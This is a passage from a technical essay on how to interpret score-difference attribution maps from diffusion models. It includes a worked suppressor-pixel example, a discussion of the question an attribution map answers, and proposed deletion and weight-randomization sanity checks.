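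If that is right, score-difference maps depend heavily on the least reliable predictions. When the class is certain, the difference is close to zero, so noisy images whose class is in doubt contribute much of a map's total value. This is an inference, since the experiments evaluate generated samples and don't measure how accurate the score difference is at each pixel.

It is also uncertain how far the finding extends to photographs. In the version published at AAAI 2026, Zhao and Schwing state the boundary result only for one-dimensional data and test the idea indirectly on images. They trained a second model to move generated samples towards their nearest neighbours in the real data. On CIFAR-10, this improved FID from 16.34 to 7.49 at a guidance scale of 4, but worsened it from 5.10 to 5.72 at 1.75. The improvement under strong guidance doesn't show that errors in the scores are concentrated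 at class boundaries.

In the one-dimensional tests, classifier-free guidance distorted the sampling paths considerably at a scale of 2.5, whereas guidance with a separate classifier changed them only slightly at a scale of 4. Zhao and Schwing suspect that dropping labels during training causes the greater distortion. If so, the training method that makes the maps possible may also introduce some of their errors.

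### An exact gradient on an uninformative pixel

Some values in the map would be misleading even if the scores were perfect. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and belongs to one of two equally common classes, + and −. The first pixel has a mean of 1 in class + and −1 in class −. The second has a mean of 0 in both, so on its own it gives no information about the class. Within each class, each pixel has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

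With class − as the reference condition and noise of standard deviation $s$, the exact score difference is

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \frac{2}{(1+s^2)^2 - 0.8^2}\,\big(1+s^2,\; -0.8\big)$$

| Noise $s$ | First pixel | Second pixel | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.56 | −4.44 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 1.19 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.41 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.077 | −0.002 | −0.03 |

Without noise, the second pixel's value is 80% as large as the first's, with the opposite sign. Using an empty prompt as the reference would change the overall strength but not the ratio between the two pixels.

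The second pixel matters because it helps to interpret the first. Suppose the first pixel is on an object, the second is on the wall behind it, and the same lamp lights both. The wall looks the same in both classes, but its brightness is a clue to the lamp's strength. If the object is bright and the wall isn't, the brightness probably comes from the object itself, which favours class +. If both are bright, the lamp is a likely explanation.

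The effect can be large. For a clean image with an object pixel of 0.5 and a wall pixel of 0, the probability of class + is 94%. Raising only the wall pixel to 1 lowers the probability to 16%. The best classifier is right 84% of the time using only the object pixel and 95% of the time using both pixels.

Statisticians call a variable like the wall pixel a suppressor, because it helps remove irrelevant variation from another variable. The gradient correctly shows that brightening the wall lowers the probability of class +, but this doesn't mean that the wall itself looks different in the two classes. An absolute or squared map makes this misreading more likely because it removes the minus sign.

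The result is similar if we read the score difference as the label's influence on the denoised estimate. Conditioning on class + lowers the model's estimate for the wall. The class explains part of the object's brightness, so the lamp was probably weaker.

Noise reduces the effect because each pixel gets its own independent noise. The covariance between the pixels stays at 0.8, but each pixel's variance rises to $1+s^2$, so their correlation falls to $0.8/(1+s^2)$. The ratio of the wall's map value to the lamp's is minus this correlation. At $s = 2$, the noisy wall predicts the lamp poorly, and its map value is 16% of the lamp's in size, with the opposite sign.

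Summing over noise levels doesn't remove the effect. With the weighting that Kong and colleagues use for their squared-difference estimator, the object pixel receives 4.15 nats and the wall pixel 1.40, which is 25% of the total. About 95% of the wall pixel's value comes from noise levels below $s = 1$. Leaving out these levels would reduce its share of the total to about 6%, but would also discard almost three-quarters of the object pixel's value.

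Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often strongly correlated, so high values just outside an object's outline might mark background that the model uses for comparison rather than background that belongs to the label.

### Naming the question that a map answers

The wall pixel is informative about which changes would alter the class probability, but not about which pixels differ between the classes. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution values have no fixed meaning until the analyst states the question. The proposed contract has five parts: the model score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive attribution.

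Language models show the problem clearly because each new token (a small piece of text) depends on both the prompt and the tokens already generated. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution, the explanation for "noir" may point mainly to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective like "noir" likely to come next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive attribution, the explanation points to "black".

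Nguyen measured this with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model, using 120 questions from a public dataset. When both the prompt and the generated text could receive attribution, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of it and the question 25%. These percentages describe only how the model chose each next token, so they don't show that the question mattered less to the answer as a whole.

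The same confusion can occur with score differences, because several related calculations explain different things.

| Calculation | What it explains | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference at one noise level | How the label's log probability changes with each pixel | The noise level and the other pixels |
| Squared difference after removing a word | How far the word moves the model's predictions | Each noisy image and the rest of the caption |
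| Standard information estimator | How much a label or caption improves the predictions | The clean photograph |
| Regeneration without a word | How the finished image changes | The starting noise and the rest of the caption |

Nguyen points out that generating a new output measures something different from re-scoring the original one, which helps to explain the weak correlations in the word-removal test. Kong and colleagues computed the squared difference on noisy copies of the original photograph, then compared it with changes in a regenerated image. The correlations show that the map poorly predicts how the image changes when it is regenerated, but not that it gives the wrong values for the quantity it was meant to measure.

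### Deleting pixels and randomizing weights

To match the test to the map, Nguyen recommends changing only the features that can receive attribution and measuring the change in the same model score. For image classifiers, this usually means a deletion test like the one Kim and colleagues used for FreeMCG. An insertion test reverses the process by starting with an empty or blurred image and adding pixels in order of attribution, which should make the class probability rise quickly.

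A well-known weakness of these tests is that the classifier's output may fall because the altered picture looks strange rather than because it lacks important evidence. A photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. A proposal at ICLR 2026 is to use a diffusion model to keep the altered images realistic.

Researchers do not appear to have applied deletion or insertion tests to score-difference maps. One obstacle is the amount of computation. The standard information estimator could measure how strongly an altered photograph still supports the label, but one estimate often takes 200 network runs, so deleting pixels in 20 stages would take about 4,000 runs per photograph.

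Realistic filling could also make a correct map look wrong. If a test removes the dog's muzzle and leaves the rest of the dog, a good diffusion model will probably generate a new muzzle. The evidence for "dog" would then hardly change, even if the map was right to highlight the muzzle. If the same diffusion model makes the map and fills the holes, an error in what it learned about dogs could affect both.

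Another test checks whether a map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains the classifier should change as its trained weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but some popular methods, such as guided back-propagation, kept producing similar maps, which mostly showed edges in the photograph, even after several layers near the output were random.

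No one appears to have published weight-randomization tests of score-difference maps either. Randomizing the whole denoiser might reveal little, since its predictions would no longer resemble noise or images. It would be more useful to randomize only the layers that bring the prompt into the network. If the map still outlined the dog, the outline would reflect how any change to those layers passes through the network, not what the model has learned about the word "dog".

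Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with shuffled labels. This test could be particularly useful for score differences. If a developer trained a diffusion model with randomly assigned labels, the labels would carry no information about new photographs, and the exact score difference would be zero at every pixel. Any pattern in the map would be an error. The retrained model would have different errors from the original, so the test wouldn't show which pixels are wrong in the original map, but it would show roughly how large a value error alone could produce.
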